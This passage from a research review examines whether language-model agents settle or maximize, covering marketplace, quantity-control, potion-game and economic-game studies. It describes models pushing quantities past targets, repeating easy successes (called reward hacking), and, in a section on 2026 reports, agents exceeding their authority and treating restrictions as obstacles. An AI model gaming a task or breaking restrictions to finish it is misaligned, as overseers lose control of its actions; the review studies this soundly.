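Cook and colleagues had expected models to be impatient because users like an assistant that gives a satisfactory answer right away, without many follow-up questions, and post-training rewards what users like. That reason has little to do with human restraint. If it explains the low thresholds, the models learned to settle from post-training, and a base model might not do the same.

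### Taking the first proposal

An agent that shops for a customer faces a similar decision. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where AI agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services from businesses run by other agents. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, wait for proposals and pay. Its instructions were to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

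All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60 percent, when hiring contractors, and in that case it chose the third proposal only 13.3 percent of the time. Most models also contacted only a small share of the businesses they found, however many there were, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them.

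Bansal and colleagues call this behavior satisficing, but a satisficer has to compare each option with a standard, and an agent can take whatever comes first without doing so. There is some evidence that the agents did check options against a standard. With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models got better results for customers than a rule that ignored extras and picked the cheapest business with the right menu. They could hardly have done this without paying attention to the extras.

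Other results suggest that the models' standards were unreliable. When the researchers increased the search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals. A satisficer would have rejected those proposals and kept looking.

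The study had no human shoppers for comparison. A person who takes the first acceptable quote may save hours of phone calls, while an agent saves only a few messages, so the usual reason for stopping early is much weaker for the agent. Agents may accept first proposals because they are trained to complete tasks, as Lu and colleagues suggested for the models that bought too readily on Amazon.

Models can change how they search without settling for a worse answer. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models to find which two of several variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but as the number grew, they increasingly used each piece of evidence to rule out many pairs at once, although the task didn't reward them for saving effort. Models trained to follow instructions did this, as did models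 trained further with reinforcement learning. But each problem had only one right answer, so the models had no adequate alternative to accept, and they wrote more as the problems got larger.

### Keeping a quantity within bounds

Tasks about job offers and shopping test whether a model stops searching early. Testing for limited wants requires a task in which having more of something is no better, or is even harmful. Body temperature is a natural example, because a healthy body keeps it near a target instead of raising it as far as possible.

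In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models simple tasks of this kind. At each step, a model read a few numbers describing the current situation, decided how much to consume or harvest, and received a score in text. In one task, it had to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes. Another task had two such quantities, each with its own target. The score fell if a quantity went too far above or below its target.

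Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often started well but then pushed one quantity far beyond its target. One model consumed more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other quantity, although the two were independent and it could have managed both. Once a model began to fail in this way, it usually didn't recover.

In a third task, a model divided a limited harvest between two goods, and each additional unit of a good was worth less than the one before. If the reward for each good is the square root of the amount harvested, and the model can harvest 10 units, then five of each gives about 4.5, while ten of one gives about 3.2. Both models nevertheless often harvested one good and ignored the other. They did much better when the researchers explicitly told them to balance the two, though they still failed occasionally.

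These failures are a problem for the inheritance argument because people have plenty of experience with having enough, and the models evidently understood the targets at first. But the models maximized something the score didn't reward. A perfect maximizer of the score would have kept both quantities at their targets and divided the harvest evenly.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the study by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, proposes several explanations. One is that reinforcement learning makes models default to getting as much as possible, and they return to this default when a task becomes confusing. Another is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. If the last few amounts were 5, 6 and 7, the next number in the text is likely to be 8, whatever the target is.

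The second explanation doesn't require the model to have learned greed from anyone. Text prediction trains a model to continue patterns, and a long list of an agent's own actions contains many of them. If this explanation is right, a model could learn limited wants from people and still lose them after enough steps. It would also explain why the models sometimes repeated pointless cycles, which a drive to get as much as possible doesn't explain. Pihlakas and colleagues leave the cause open. Their study tested only two models and didn't compare base and post-trained versions, so it can't determine the cause.

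The models' failures varied from task to task. When the task was to harvest a resource that grew back, one model slowed the resource's growth by taking too much, but never used it up. The other let the resource grow to its maximum and then took too little.

### When people go on and models repeat themselves

In all these tasks, the researchers chose the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own. Five models each played a potion-brewing game 50 times, and their results were compared with those of 175 people who had played it earlier. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions and then tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. The recipes never changed, and the player found out only whether the attempt had worked. After the last turn, players took a surprise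 test on every potion. Nobody received extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

People varied their choices about as much as if they had divided their turns equally among 5.3 of the six potions, but they repeated the previous potion 54 percent of the time. They succeeded on 40 percent of their turns during the game and on 64 percent of the test questions about those six potions.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they kept brewing potions they had already worked out. They and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the easier, two-ingredient potions more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people, and it got nearly everything right on the test.

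Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as reward hacking, since the models collected easy successes. It could also be satisficing, where a player looks for a recipe that works and stops searching after finding one, having met an aspiration level. But a player trying to maximize successes would also repeat a known recipe, because known recipes never fail. Repetition in this game therefore can't show whether a model is satisficing or maximizing successes.

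People did neither, and gave up certain successes to learn recipes that nobody had asked them to learn. So in this game most of the models settled sooner than people did. To learn from people when to stop, a model would also have to learn when they get bored or curious and move on. The models' runs also varied less than people's, and telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the student participants made little difference. Even Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, matched people's choice of goals poorly.

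### Games and questions about money

Researchers have also had models play the games that economists use to study people. In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people. Teo cites this figure in his review and notes that many such studies take their human results from older experiments instead of testing people and models together. In another study he reviews, which used games of 100 rounds, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than a typical person, while Llama 3 was less so.

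A model that gives up the gain from betrayal and cooperates isn't necessarily moderate, since a model that maximized the two players' total payoff would also cooperate. A model could also be generous to another player and still pursue a user's goal without limit.

Cook and colleagues found that models' generosity depends heavily on how the game is described. In their version of the dictator game, a model chose how much of a sum to offer another player and would lose nothing if that player refused. Most models offered close to half, showing a stronger preference for equality than people typically do, though Gemma 3 offered nothing. The researchers then presented the same payoffs as a currency trader's decision about how large a discount to offer a buyer. Offers generally moved toward zero, and two Llama 4 models offered nothing.

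Judging by the models' written reasoning, the original wording seems to have led them to draw on academic research about such games more than the trading version did. This differs from the retrieval Teo describes, because here the research made models more generous than the classical solution. The trading version also removes much of the social reason for sharing, and people too give less when the other player is more distant. Still, a model's restraint won't help much in commercial work if it disappears when a problem looks like a financial trade.

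Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. In one of a pair of questions, someone who has received $1,000 can take another $500 for certain or a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In the other, someone who has received $2,000 must either lose $500 for certain or accept a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000, and most people gamble. Yet both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

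On questions about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about probability and other beliefs, more advanced models made fewer of the mistakes people make. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

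This suggests that a model can become more accurate than people without losing human-like preferences. But these preferences aren't necessarily moderate, since gambling to avoid a certain loss can make a bad situation worse. Bini and colleagues also suspect that the preferences come partly from training on human feedback. If so, the models learned them at least partly from raters, not just from text. That seems at odds with the finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people, though answering a question is a different task from predicting someone else's answer. The models in the study are at least two generations old.

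### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorized to do while pursuing a task. This is good evidence that such agents aren't reliably moderate, but it is little evidence of what they learned from text, because their developers had also trained them heavily with reinforcement learning. If training rewards an agent for completing tasks and doesn't penalize it enough for ignoring restrictions, the agent can learn to treat restrictions as obstacles even if it had learned from text to respect them.

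The reports can't show how often this happens either. When an agent reaches a restriction and stops, its developer has no incident to report, so the public reports mostly cover agents that didn't stop. An agent can also exceed its authority without maximizing anything, for example by breaking a rule to reach a modest target that it can't reach by permitted means.

Training agents to complete tasks could also explain why they settle for the first proposal in one setting and break rules in another. Completion gives an agent a clear place to stop but doesn't limit what it does before then. Such an agent would stop quickly when a task is easy and keep trying when it is hard. Simon's satisficer instead lowers its aspiration level when the search is difficult. No study discussed here tests this explanation.

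### Missing tests of base models

Separating the effect of text from that of post-training would require testing base models alongside their post-trained versions. None of the studies of job search, shopping, bounded quantities or goal selection did this, and no published study appears to compare when such pairs stop searching. The closest evidence would come from the stopping experiment in Psych-201, but Binz and colleagues did not report its result separately.

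The test would be fairly easy to run on a family such as Olmo 3, whose developers released the base model and its post-trained versions. Researchers could write the beginning of a job seeker's diary, end it just after an offer arrives, and measure the probability the model assigns to the job seeker accepting. Repeating this with different wages would show the wage at which acceptance becomes more likely than refusal. They could then give the same text to the versions trained on example answers and with reinforcement learning to see at which stage that wage changes.

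However, the threshold would depend on the kind of document. A base model might accept a low wage when continuing a diary, calculate the best rule when continuing an economics exercise, and do something different when continuing an AI agent's log, so researchers would need to test all three. If the model accepted a low wage in the diary but searched without limit in the agent's log, it would have learned from text that people stop at good enough, but would not apply this to AI agents.
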